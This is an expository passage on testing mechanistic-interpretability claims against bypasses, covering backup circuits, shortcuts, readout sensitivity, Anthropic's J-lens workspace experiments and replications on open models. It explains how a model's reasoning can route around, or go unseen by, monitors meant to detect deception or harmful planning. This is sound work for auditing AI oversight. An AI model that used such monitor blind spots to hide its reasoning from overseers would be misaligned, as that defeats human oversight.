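# Testing Claims About a Model's Internal Mechanisms Against Shortcuts and Bypasses

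## What a claim about an internal mechanism asserts, and what counts as a bypass

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Researchers identify parts of a network, work out what each part contributes, and check their account by changing the part and observing the output. Much of the interest comes from safety. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals. Developers and auditors increasingly treat findings about one part of a model as evidence about the whole model. They argue, for example, that a model is not planning harm because the part that would show such planning shows no sign of it.

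A *mechanism claim* is a statement about behaviour or safety that rests on this kind of inspection. The *examined mechanism* is the inspected part, such as a few components or a set of directions in the model's internal vectors. A mechanism claim can fail even when every finding about that part is true, because the model might produce the same behaviour without it. A *bypass* is any case in which the model does so. Current language models have many possible bypasses because of how they move information around.

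### How a transformer moves information

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at one layer and one position is an *activation*. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

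A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It reads the vector, computes something and adds the result. Researchers call the running vector at each position the *residual stream*, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a sum. Let h₀ be the starting vector, and let a and m be what the attention heads and the MLP of each layer add. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after three layers is

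h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃)

Whatever layer 1 wrote is still in the total at layer 30 unless a later component writes the opposite. A component in layer 30 can use it directly, even if no layer in between has used or changed it.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor a model at a single point. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers which parts of a model might be bottlenecks, meaning parts that information must pass through to reach the output. The whole residual stream after a given layer might qualify, but it is hard to interpret. Single neurons, attention heads and learned features are easier to interpret, but Mueller sees no reason to expect them to be bottlenecks. The number of possible paths between two components grows exponentially with the number of layers between them.

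Researchers find out what a component does by interfering with it while the model runs. *Ablation* removes the component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to the value it takes on some other input. A *swap* replaces one internal concept with another and leaves the rest of the activation alone. In one example from Anthropic's workspace study of July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When the researchers replace "spider" with "ant" inside the model, its top answer changes from 8 to 6. *Clamping* holds part of an activation at its original value while something else changes. If an effect disappears under the clamp, it was travelling through the clamped part.

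### Represented, used, absent

Reports about a model's interior make claims of very different strength, often in similar words.

The weakest claim is that the model represents something. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what a model's activations encode from what the model causally uses. Its example is a classic false-belief test in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while Maxi is out. A researcher might train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, and find that it can predict where Maxi believes the chocolate to be. This would show that the information is there, but not that the model's answer depends on it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the concept.

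Supporting the stronger claim that a behaviour runs through a mechanism requires an intervention. The mechanism is usually described as a *circuit*, a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. Researchers call a circuit necessary if the behaviour degrades when they remove it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they leave the circuit running and overwrite everything else with values from another input. Small circuits seldom pass both tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour, so part of the behaviour runs through components outside the circuit, even on the inputs the researchers chose.

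*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts such questions using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactuals. The counterfactual rung includes questions about whether a behaviour would still have occurred if a given internal feature had been absent. This is close to what a safety assessor wants to know, but each such question is about a single occasion.

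The claim that matters most for safety goes further than any of this. It holds that the mechanism is clean and that the behaviour is therefore absent. Written out, the argument has these steps:

1. If the examined mechanism were producing the behaviour, the tool would show a sign of it.
2. The tool shows no sign.
3. So the examined mechanism is not producing the behaviour.
4. The behaviour never occurs without the examined mechanism.
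5. So the behaviour is not occurring.

Step 1 is a premise about the tool, and an auditor can test it by applying the tool to cases where the mechanism is known to be at work. Step 2 is an observation. Step 4, the *exclusivity premise*, differs from both because it covers every input and every route through the network, so successful interventions do little to support it. Suppose that altering a mechanism changes the model's behaviour on all fifty prompts tested. This shows that the mechanism can produce the behaviour and did so on those prompts, but the model could still have another way to produce it, and one such bypass would make the premise false.

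Few people write down the exclusivity premise. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) calls in its title for disclosing such assumptions in general, and it audits ten well-known publications in the field. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that covers 30% of a model's computation and announces that it found no deception circuit. They say the team should state how much it searched, for example only the connections in the top tenth by importance, and should not claim that no such circuit exists. An assurance case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, needs to state the premise separately and give evidence for it.

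The premise may hold in some cases. Planning harm in an unfamiliar situation presumably takes several steps of reasoning, and if a model can do such reasoning in only one place, monitoring that place is very useful. The workspace study gives this idea some support, since heavily suppressing the representations its tool reads brought accuracy on multi-step questions close to zero. But Anthropic's researchers declined to claim that monitoring those representations is sufficient. They suggest that a misbehaviour might no longer depend on them if training has reinforced it often enough.

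### Ways around a mechanism

The simplest bypass is a parallel route. Suppose an answer wins if its score is at least 2 points above its rival's, and two components each add 3 points. If either one is ablated, the answer still wins by 3, so a researcher who tests components one at a time and watches only the answer will conclude that neither matters. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Mueller argues that the field's standard methods systematically miss such causes because they look for components whose removal changes the outcome. Researchers found something close to this in Pythia 70M, a small open model. They traced what looked like a single skill, continuing numbered lists, to two mechanisms, one that promotes the next item in a series and one that copies from lists earlier in the same text. Finding the first mechanism inactive would therefore not rule out that the model would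 write the next number. Similarly, if erasing a concept from the activations doesn't change behaviour, the concept may be unused, or the model may hold a second copy.

A backup route is harder to find because it seems to do nothing until something else breaks. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model correctly continues with "Mary", and three heads do most of the copying of the name. When researchers ablate those three, other heads partly take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how hard such backups are to detect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each alone in the intact model places a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, little better than chance. Ranking them by how much their effect grows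 once the three main heads are gone raises the figure to 94%.

Even with a backup of this kind, the examined mechanism produces the behaviour in the undamaged model. The backup becomes dangerous when somebody acts on the finding. A developer might delete the circuit behind a deceptive behaviour and certify the edited model, while a backup keeps the behaviour going. Even before anyone acts, the backup will make ablation understate how much the main mechanism was contributing.

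Whether backups really lie idle is now in doubt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters to judge statements true or false, and found that one or two neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. They then turned that core signal down by degrees instead of deleting it. Call the dose λ: it is +1 in the untouched model, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when the core holds the value belonging to the opposite answer. Over that range the contribution E of a later component followed a straight line,

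E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is a baseline and γ a fixed slope. For most of the components with a reliable slope (52 of 68, out of 81 tested) γ was negative. Such a component typically pulls against the verdict in the healthy model, and pulls less as the core signal fades. Past some dose it starts to support the verdict. Nothing switches on. The component was a counterweight all along, and a single deletion, which samples the line at one point, makes it look like a spare part coming to life.

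In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. Some of the other three may still be backups in the older sense. The components tested in the larger models were chosen because their output directions visibly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so they may not be representative. The result still helps auditors a little, because if the opposition is there before any damage, they can look for it in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues found that the weights alone give a fair indication of which components are strongly coupled to the core.

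A *shortcut* is a simpler computation that gives the same answers as the supposed mechanism on the inputs tested, so the supposed mechanism may not be in use at all. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. On a collection of anglers' photographs, a model that recognises fish and a model that recognises fingers would score alike, but a picture of a fish on a plate would distinguish them. Similarly, a model could refuse dangerous requests because it has assessed the danger, or because the requests in the test set share a vocabulary. In the second case, a claim that relies on the danger-assessing mechanism would have no basis.

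In the workspace study, *automatic computation* means computation that continues unchanged when researchers alter or suppress the representations their tool reads. In one experiment, the model continues a passage with a fixed line width. It breaks its lines at about the right column, so it must be keeping track of length somewhere, yet no number appears in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties doesn't move the line break. When asked how long the line is, the model does bring the number into the readable representations, and the same swap changes its answer. The model had the information in both tasks but used the representations the tool reads only when asked for the length.

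The remaining case, content in a format that the tool cannot read, is not strictly a bypass of the mechanism. In the workspace study, swaps worked well for countries and badly for number words. The study's tool has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and Anthropic's researchers offered two possible explanations. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, which would be a real bypass. Or it may handle them inside the workspace, along directions that do not line up with the tool's directions for "three" or "seven". The mechanism would then be working as the theory predicts, but the tool would fail to detect it. Exclusivity could still hold, while step 1 of the argument above, that the tool would have shown a sign, would fail.

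The difference matters for repairs, because a blind instrument needs improving, while a real bypass requires monitoring another part of the model. It matters much less to an assessor deciding whether to accept a claim today, because both produce a clean readout on a model that misbehaves. As with the number words, even the people who ran the experiment may be unable to tell which one occurred. An assessor who counts only real bypasses will overestimate how reliable the readout is.

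### What a silent readout is worth

Both kinds of miss look the same from outside, so one number can cover them. *Readout sensitivity* is the share of true cases of a behaviour in which the tool shows a sign of it. This number, the false-alarm rate and a prior probability together determine how likely the behaviour still is when the tool shows no sign of it.

Suppose an auditor has 100,000 transcripts, the model behaves deceptively in 1% of them, and the tool falsely flags 5% of the rest. The tool then leaves 94,050 of the 99,000 non-deceptive transcripts unflagged. Its sensitivity determines how many of the 1,000 deceptive transcripts it also leaves unflagged.

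| Readout sensitivity | Silent and deceptive | Silent and innocent | Probability of deception, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 94,050 | 0.11% |
| 50% | 500 | 94,050 | 0.53% |
| 0% | 1,000 | 94,050 | 1.05% |

At 90% sensitivity, silence cuts the probability to about a ninth of its original value. At 50%, it cuts the probability by slightly less than half. At zero, the probability rises slightly above the original 1%, because false alarms remove some innocent transcripts but no deceptive ones from the unflagged set. Silence carries no information when sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate, here 5%. For any prior, silence multiplies the odds of the behaviour by (1 − s)/(1 − f), where s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate.

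Auditors can easily measure the wrong s. Suppose the tool catches 95% of deceptive cases that use the examined mechanism, but 40% of deceptive cases bypass it. Ignoring chance alarms on the cases that bypass it, the true sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%, and the probability of deception when the tool raises no alarm is about 0.46%. An auditor who used 95% as the sensitivity would have reported 0.05%, which is too low by a factor of more than eight. Improving the tool until it caught every case that uses the mechanism would hardly help, since the probability would still be 0.42%. Reading the same transcript at more layers or token positions wouldn't help either if the content is at none of them.

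Auditors therefore have to measure sensitivity on cases identified by the behaviour itself. If they collect test cases by searching for transcripts in which the tool fired, the sample will contain no bypasses, and the measured sensitivity will be near 100% whatever the true value is.

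## Swapping and suppressing concepts inside a production model

An auditor looking for bypasses needs cases in which the model is certainly using a piece of information, whether or not the monitoring tool detects it. Many ordinary tasks provide such cases. For example, a model must represent the language of a Spanish passage somewhere to continue it in good Spanish, and it must have some measure of line length to break lines at the right column. Researchers can look for that information with their tool, change it where the tool finds it, and see whether the behaviour changes too.

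Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic swapped and suppressed concepts inside a production model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Their study is the most direct evidence of bypass in a production model, and good evidence that some kinds of reasoning depend heavily on the part of the model their tool can read.

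The experiments test a prediction from global workspace theory, a theory in neuroscience. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) explain the theory, which two of them helped to develop, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and share a small workspace. Whatever enters the workspace becomes available to all the processors, for speech, planning or any other use. Routine operations run without the workspace. If a language model has a similar division, tampering with its workspace should disrupt flexible reasoning but leave routine work intact.

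### From an activation to a list of words

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

A small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and token position t passes through the remaining layers and shifts the residual stream at the last layer. The shift occurs both at position t and at later positions, because attention carries information forward. For small changes, the shift is proportional to the change. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives that gives this proportion for each pair of input and output numbers.

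A Jacobian computed on one text mixes the model's general tendency to voice a concept with the particular use that this text makes of it. Gurnee and colleagues wanted only the general tendency, so they averaged over positions and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from text resembling the model's training data. This gives one square matrix for each layer:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all texts

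(For Sonnet 4.5, "final" in practice means the last layer but one, because including the very last block sometimes added noise.) The remaining step uses the model's own unembedding matrix W, which normally turns the last activation into a score for every token:

readout = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ) · h(ℓ, t) ) )

Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words for that layer and position. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and applies W directly, as if every layer used the same coordinates as the final one. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the two tools on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using a version of the question about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

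At each layer, every token in the vocabulary now has its own direction, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions in an activation, so sums of enough of these vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit each sum to a few vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The *J-space* is the set of activations that these limited sums can produce. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is the difference between the two.

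The readout makes sense only in a band of layers that starts a little over a third of the way through the model and ends shortly before the output. Within that band, the J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance of the activations. *J-Space* points out that this doesn't mean the component takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions or holds a tenth of the information. The rest of the activation is unlabeled, so it could contain information for tracking punctuation or an important concept whose name takes two tokens.

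A swap uses the same vectors. Let v be the J-lens vector for "spider" and w the one for "ant". The researchers find the numbers a and b for which a·v + b·w comes closest to the activation h, and then exchange them:

h′ = h + (b − a)·v + (a − b)·w

If the activation contained 5 units of "spider" and half a unit of "ant", the swap leaves it with half a unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same, so any other copy of the spider concept, stored along other directions, is still there. If the answer changes anyway, the model was relying on the copy that the lens reads.

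### Reasoning that runs through the J-space

Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues then tried 50 factual questions that also require an unspoken intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer matched the replacement in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" could change the answer directly, without affecting the reasoning, if the vector for "spider" contains a little of the vector for "8". In that case, the swap should start to work at the same depth in the network as swapping "8" for "6". Instead, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs.

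These results show that the J-space can steer the answer, but a copy of the concept elsewhere might steer it equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the activations over many prompts that imply China through different clues, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. They split the resulting direction into its J-space component, which held only 10 to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. On 90 prompts, swapping the J-space component redirected 61% of answers, compared with 28% for the remainder.

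That 28% could come from a bypass, in which later layers read "France" directly from the altered remainder and use it to produce the answer, along a route the lens does not detect. Or later layers could use the altered remainder to recompute "France" and write it into the J-space, and the answer could come from there. To distinguish these explanations, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the remainder swap while clamping the intermediate's J-space coordinates to their values from an undisturbed run. An effect that travelled by a direct route would have survived. The effect fell from 28% to 6%, so most of it had passed through the J-space.

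The same method gave an even clearer result for verbal reports, in which the model had to think of an item in some category and then name it. Swapping the J-space part of a concept brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder and zero for swapping the remainder under the clamp.

The clamp rules out a strong second route from the remainder to the answer, at least on these prompts, but not a weak one. Because the clamp held the J-space at its original values, the J-space still contained "China" while the remainder pointed towards France, and the answer nearly always followed the J-space. A parallel route too weak to overturn that signal would also have produced the 6% result, and it might still matter when the J-space holds nothing relevant. The test also covers only what the averaged direction captured. If the model also stores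 the intermediate in a form that varies from prompt to prompt, averaging would have removed it.

### The same fact by another route

To test for bypass, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model four kinds of task on each of eight short passages whose language is obvious but never named. In one example, the passage is in Spanish and the swap replaces the concept "Spanish" with "French". The model then answers "French" when asked what language the passage is in. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it names Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its answer for the pre-euro currency changes from the peseta to the franc. But when asked to continue the passage, it still writes fluent Spanish. It also still detects a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text, even though the swap has replaced "Spanish" with the language of the inserted sentence.

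The same swap on the same passages changed the model's reports and inferences on essentially every trial, but left its continuations and its detection of intruding sentences largely unchanged. If the swap had changed nothing, a poor choice of vector could have explained the result. Its success on some tasks makes that explanation less likely for the others. The model evidently has at least two ways to use the fact that a text is Spanish, and the lens gives access to one of them.

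The readout alone would not have shown this, because the name of the language appeared in it at similar rates in all four kinds of task. When the model continued a Spanish text, its use of Spanish did not depend on the concept "Spanish", even when that word was near the top of the readout. A concept can appear in the examined mechanism and be correct, yet have no bearing on what the model is doing. Likewise, seeing a reassuring word such as "honest" in the J-space would not establish that the model's next action depends on it.

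The language experiment has one gap. Gurnee and colleagues describe the swap as covering the question's tokens. Later tokens can still attend to the passage, so the continuation may draw on the representation of Spanish there, which might even be readable.

The line-length experiment described earlier closes that gap, because its swap covers every position in the text. The pattern held across eleven passages. In one of them, the model gave the length of a line as 46, with numbers in the readout at twenty positions, and the swap changed the answer to 65. When asked only for the first letter of the count, the model answered F without writing a number. Numbers appeared in the readout at more positions than before, and the swap changed the answer to S.

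This experiment has a different weakness. When the readout contains no numbers, the coordinates for the forties and the sixties are both close to zero, so swapping them could hardly have moved the line breaks. The important result is that the model broke its lines correctly while the lens showed no count. The two experiments support each other because the swap demonstrably had something to act on in the first and covered every position in the second.

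| Task | Information needed | Visible in the readout? | Does the swap change the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Language | Yes | Yes |
| Name an author who wrote in it | Language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Language | Yes | No |
| Detect a sentence in another language | Language | Yes | No |
| State the length of the line | Line length | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of the length | Line length | Yes | Yes |
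| Continue with correct line breaks | Line length | No | No |

Grammar gave a similar result to line length. One passage stops where the next word must be an adjective. When asked for that word, the model predicts "unacceptable", and nothing like "adjective" appears in the readout. The label does appear, at three positions, when the model is asked what part of speech comes next. The same pattern holds for tense, tone, and British versus American spelling. In every case, the model's predictions fit the property whether or not its name appears in the readout.

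The readout can also show a property that the text lacks. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the readout. A separate probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly responded to this instruction, although it did respond to real Python code. So an instruction in the prompt can change the output of a J-space monitor without changing the model's underlying classification of the code.

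### Bypasses within a single task

A single computation can depend on the J-space for some steps and not for others. Given "(4+17)*2+7=", Sonnet 4.5 correctly answers 49. Gurnee and colleagues traced which J-lens vectors fed into which others during this calculation, then tested the resulting diagram with swaps. The number 21 appears in the J-space already computed, and swapping the 4 or the 17 has essentially no effect on the answer, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

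The later steps are easier to see. A "doubled" vector helps turn 21 into 42, and replacing it with "tripled" makes the model answer 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 makes 70 much more likely, and replacing 21 with 63 makes 133, or 63 × 2 + 7, much more likely. The model therefore operates on these intermediate values. However, most of the influence on the final answer in the diagram flows through the unlabelled remainder. An auditor reading only the named parts would see a sensible outline of the calculation that lacks the first step.

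A second case tests restraint. One sentence mentions croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, implying France without naming it. The model must name either that country or a different one, depending on the instruction. Across 63 items of this kind, the researchers removed the implied concept from either the early or the late part of the readable band. Late removal made the model less likely to produce the implied word under both instructions. Early removal barely affected naming, but the model produced the word about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing another concept of the same category had a much smaller effect.

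So the model needed the early representation to withhold the word, but not to produce it. Testing only naming would have suggested that the early representation was unnecessary. Whether a model uses a mechanism can depend on the instruction as well as on the information involved.

Whether a behaviour relies on the J-space may also depend on the distance between the words involved. Dehaene and colleagues proposed an experiment modelled on animal conditioning, in which learning across a time gap appears to require awareness. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a variable number of distracting words in between. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired the prediction when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. If this result holds up, a test on short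 sequences could find that a behaviour bypasses the J-space even though the same behaviour relies on it in longer text.

### Suppressing the J-space wholesale

Swaps test one concept at a time, so to find out what the J-space does in general, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed its strongest contents. At every token position, across a band of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's projection onto each. They spared vectors for words among the undisturbed model's ten most likely next tokens, since removing those would simply have blocked the output it was about to produce. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

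At most positions in ordinary text, ablation changed the model's predictions far less than it changed its answers to the two-step questions. The predictions that changed tended to depend on something the model had to infer from context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without that information, the model stayed fluent but wrote something more generic.

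The researchers then ran a battery of fourteen tasks. Five came through even heavy ablation at or near full strength:

- multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam benchmark
- picking the odd one out
- extracting answers from a passage
- classifying sentiment
- judging whether a sentence is acceptable English

Seven others fell well below the score of an undamaged Haiku 4.5:

- two-step reasoning
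- completing analogies
- decoding a Caesar cipher
- summarising
- translating
- writing sonnets
- answering trivia questions from TriviaQA

The remaining two were versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model's performance fell much more when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing lets the model put in the text what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. If so, when intermediate steps disappear from the readout, an auditor may find them in the text.

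Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), overstates this experiment by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active in the readable band, and the procedure removes ten, minus the exceptions. This was clearly enough to wreck two-step reasoning. But if the model can still do a task after the removal, it might be using what remains of the J-space, or other components might be compensating. Success on a task after the removal is therefore weaker evidence of bypass than the language experiment, where the researchers changed the specific fact that the task required.

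Some of the loss on demanding tasks may be general disruption. In related experiments on how the model describes experience, removing more vectors or intervening in later layers tended to make the responses incoherent, and Haiku 4.5 lost coherence before it lost anything more specific. *J-Space* calls the selectivity "substantial but not really absolute", which seems fair.

Performance suffered on TriviaQA, which is largely a test of recall, but held up on MMLU. The TriviaQA result is surprising because Anthropic counts recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, and the study itself gives one-step factual recall as an example of a task that can do without it. The format may explain the difference, since a multiple-choice question includes the right answer and a trivia question does not. But that explanation is post hoc, and few people would have predicted the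 difference from the names of the tasks.

### When the lens is at fault

A failed swap can mean that the model bypasses the J-space, or that the lens has the wrong direction for the concept. Gurnee and colleagues encountered this ambiguity when they tested whether the same swap could change the answers to many different questions. For instance, replacing France with China should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The expected answer ranked first after the swap in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words. The swap worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for number words.

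Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes from 76 to 101, so some of the failures occurred because the swap was too weak. Success also depended on how active the original concept's vector was before the intervention, which was strongly for countries and weakly for number words. This pattern is equally consistent with a real bypass and a faulty lens.

In other experiments in the study, swapping numbers did work when the model was reporting the length of a line and in the middle of the arithmetic problem, so the lens can work on numbers. The study doesn't establish why the number-word questions are different. An auditor who had tested the lens only on line lengths would have overestimated how well it handles numbers elsewhere.

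The lens was part of the problem for the many words that take several tokens, because it has only one vector for each token. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative, the template lens, for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to it and stop just before it. They averaged the model's activations at the stopping point, subtracted the average for all the other words, and corrected for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway.

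The next comparison of the two lenses used questions whose unspoken intermediate concept was one to four tokens long. The J-lens did well on single tokens but got much worse as the words grew longer, both at showing the concept and at swapping it. The template lens performed about equally well at every length. For example, when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian". Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changes the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors for the opening fragments of the two names does not.

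The apparent bypasses on these questions were at least partly measurement failures by the J-lens, since the template lens recovered much of what it missed. However, the template lens sometimes shows the answer in early layers instead of the intermediate step, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance. Still, before concluding that a computation bypasses the examined mechanism, auditors can check whether a tool built in a different way finds the same concept.

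J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether the averaged Jacobian is a poor approximation so far from the output. A computation that finished in those layers would not be readable with the J-lens until its result appeared in a later layer.

### What "automatic" can and cannot explain

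Gurnee and colleagues chose the word "automatic" by loose analogy with things people do without thinking. They acknowledge that it isn't always obvious which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest defining a language model's automatic tasks as those that don't need it.

The definition is useful for sorting results, but it makes the statement that automatic computations bypass the J-space true by definition, and it doesn't identify which computations are automatic. Continuing a Spanish text counts as automatic because the swap didn't change it, and would have counted as flexible if the swap had. The label therefore can't be used to predict whether a new behaviour bypasses the J-space, because finding out whether the behaviour is automatic requires the same experiment.

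The study does offer something closer to a prediction, which is that the J-space should come into play when the model has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context calls for. This explains why naming the first letter of a line's length requires a readable count and placing the line break does not. Presumably the model has seen many line breaks in training and can use a dedicated circuit for them, but has rarely had to do the other task. The criterion also suggests that a new and complicated scheme that requires combining facts in ways the model hasn't practised would probably pass through the J-space.

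Nobody can say beforehand, though, how much flexible hand-over many tasks of practical interest involve. The researchers chose their examples because the distinction was clear in them, and they write that they have "no way of predicting in advance" whether an arbitrary computation will engage the J-space. The first addition in the arithmetic problem, 4 + 17, shows how hard such predictions can be, since it is not obviously more routine than the steps that follow it.

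Gurnee and colleagues apply the same caution to safety, and don't assume that every misaligned plan would pass through the J-space. They present the J-lens as a tool for auditors to use alongside other methods. In several cases in the study, the lens displayed a model's unspoken strategic assessments. These cases show that such thinking can appear in the J-space, but they don't show how often it fails to appear there.

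One of the study's two reasons for caution is its single-token vocabulary, which might not clearly show a plan whose central idea has no one-token name. The other, that heavily reinforced misbehaviour could stop depending on the J-space, is an extrapolation. The selectivity experiments compare different tasks at a single point in time, some of which the model has presumably practised far more than others. None of them trains one behaviour repeatedly and checks whether it stops depending on the J-space, so the study does not show how much practice that would take, or whether it would happen at all.

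## Repeating the workspace tests on other models

Only Anthropic can run the J-lens on Claude, because fitting the lens requires the model's weights. Other researchers have repeated the workspace experiments on models with public weights, sometimes with controls missing from the original study. In several of these models, researchers can also read concepts and change the output by swapping them, but the evidence that the models' reasoning depends on those concepts is patchier.

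### A replication on Qwen

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote the review at Anthropic's request and ran the experiments with two trainees, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts instead of Anthropic's 1,000 because Anthropic's checks suggest that 10 work almost as well.

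Several findings carried over. Swapping a concept changed what Qwen reported, but only weakly. Telling the model to think about something was moderately successful in changing the readout. The multilingual tests worked for both reading and swapping concepts.

Nanda couldn't reproduce the poetry or arithmetic results in Qwen. In Claude, replacing a planned rhyme word also changes the words that lead up to it, and the intermediate values of a sum appear in successive bands of layers. Nanda suspects the cause is experimenter error or a weaker model, so the failures don't show that Qwen does this work outside its J-space. But he had singled out the arithmetic bands as especially compelling evidence of step-by-step computation, and that evidence now comes only from Anthropic's models.

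On two-hop questions, which require an unspoken intermediate fact, swapping the intermediate changed some of Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. If Qwen found a capital by first identifying the country, for example, there should be layers where the country is present but the capital is not yet, and swapping the country should work better in those layers.

Nanda's explanation is that the pairs of facts were too closely related. Take the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The vector for Paris may be roughly the vector for France plus a fixed "capital city" component c, and likewise for other countries:

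v(Paris) ≈ v(France) + c

v(Beijing) ≈ v(China) + c

A swap moves the activation along the difference between two vectors, and in that difference c cancels:

v(Beijing) − v(Paris) ≈ v(China) − v(France)

Replacing the country would then push the activation in nearly the same direction as replacing the capital. The model could get "something French" from the champagne and "a capital city" from the question in parallel, then add them. Swapping France for China would still change the answer, even though the model never took the intermediate step.

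In Anthropic's models, swapping the intermediate took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer and was much more effective in the middle layers. If the linear account were true of Claude, the two swaps should work about equally well at the same layers. On some of the Qwen prompts, however, Nanda found the two swaps comparably effective, as that account predicts. A success rate for intermediate swaps on a new model therefore means little until someone has also run the answer swap at each layer.

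### What a channel carries

A model can depend on a channel without using it the way an auditor assumes. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) set out four tests, which they call rungs, to find out what a channel contributes. They developed the tests on AFGW, a 6.9-million-parameter language model with a built-in workspace, so they could list every route that information could take.

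Each input describes four people, four objects and four places. One module of AFGW reads only the facts about who holds what. Another, the location module, reads only the facts about who is where, and two more read no facts. The modules communicate only through a shared broadcast. "Where is Jeff?" is a local question, which the location module can answer from its own memory. "Where is the football?" is a composition question, because the location module first needs information from the broadcast about who has the football.

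In the first test, He and Wu set the broadcast to zero. Before this change, their four main models answered 98% of composition questions and 99% of local questions correctly. Without the broadcast, composition accuracy fell to between 21 and 27%, but local accuracy fell by at most 2.3 percentage points, so the change had not simply broken the network.

They also calculated a *memory-only reference*, the score of the best possible predictor that sees only the question and the answering module's own memory. This score was 46 to 53% on the composition questions. An ordinary ablation would have shown only the total fall of about 74 points, but the reference divides it into two parts. The drop from 98% to about 50% was unavoidable, because the answering module had no other source for the missing facts. The further drop to about 24% was learned, because the models had come to rely so heavily on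 the broadcast that they failed to use the information in their own memory.

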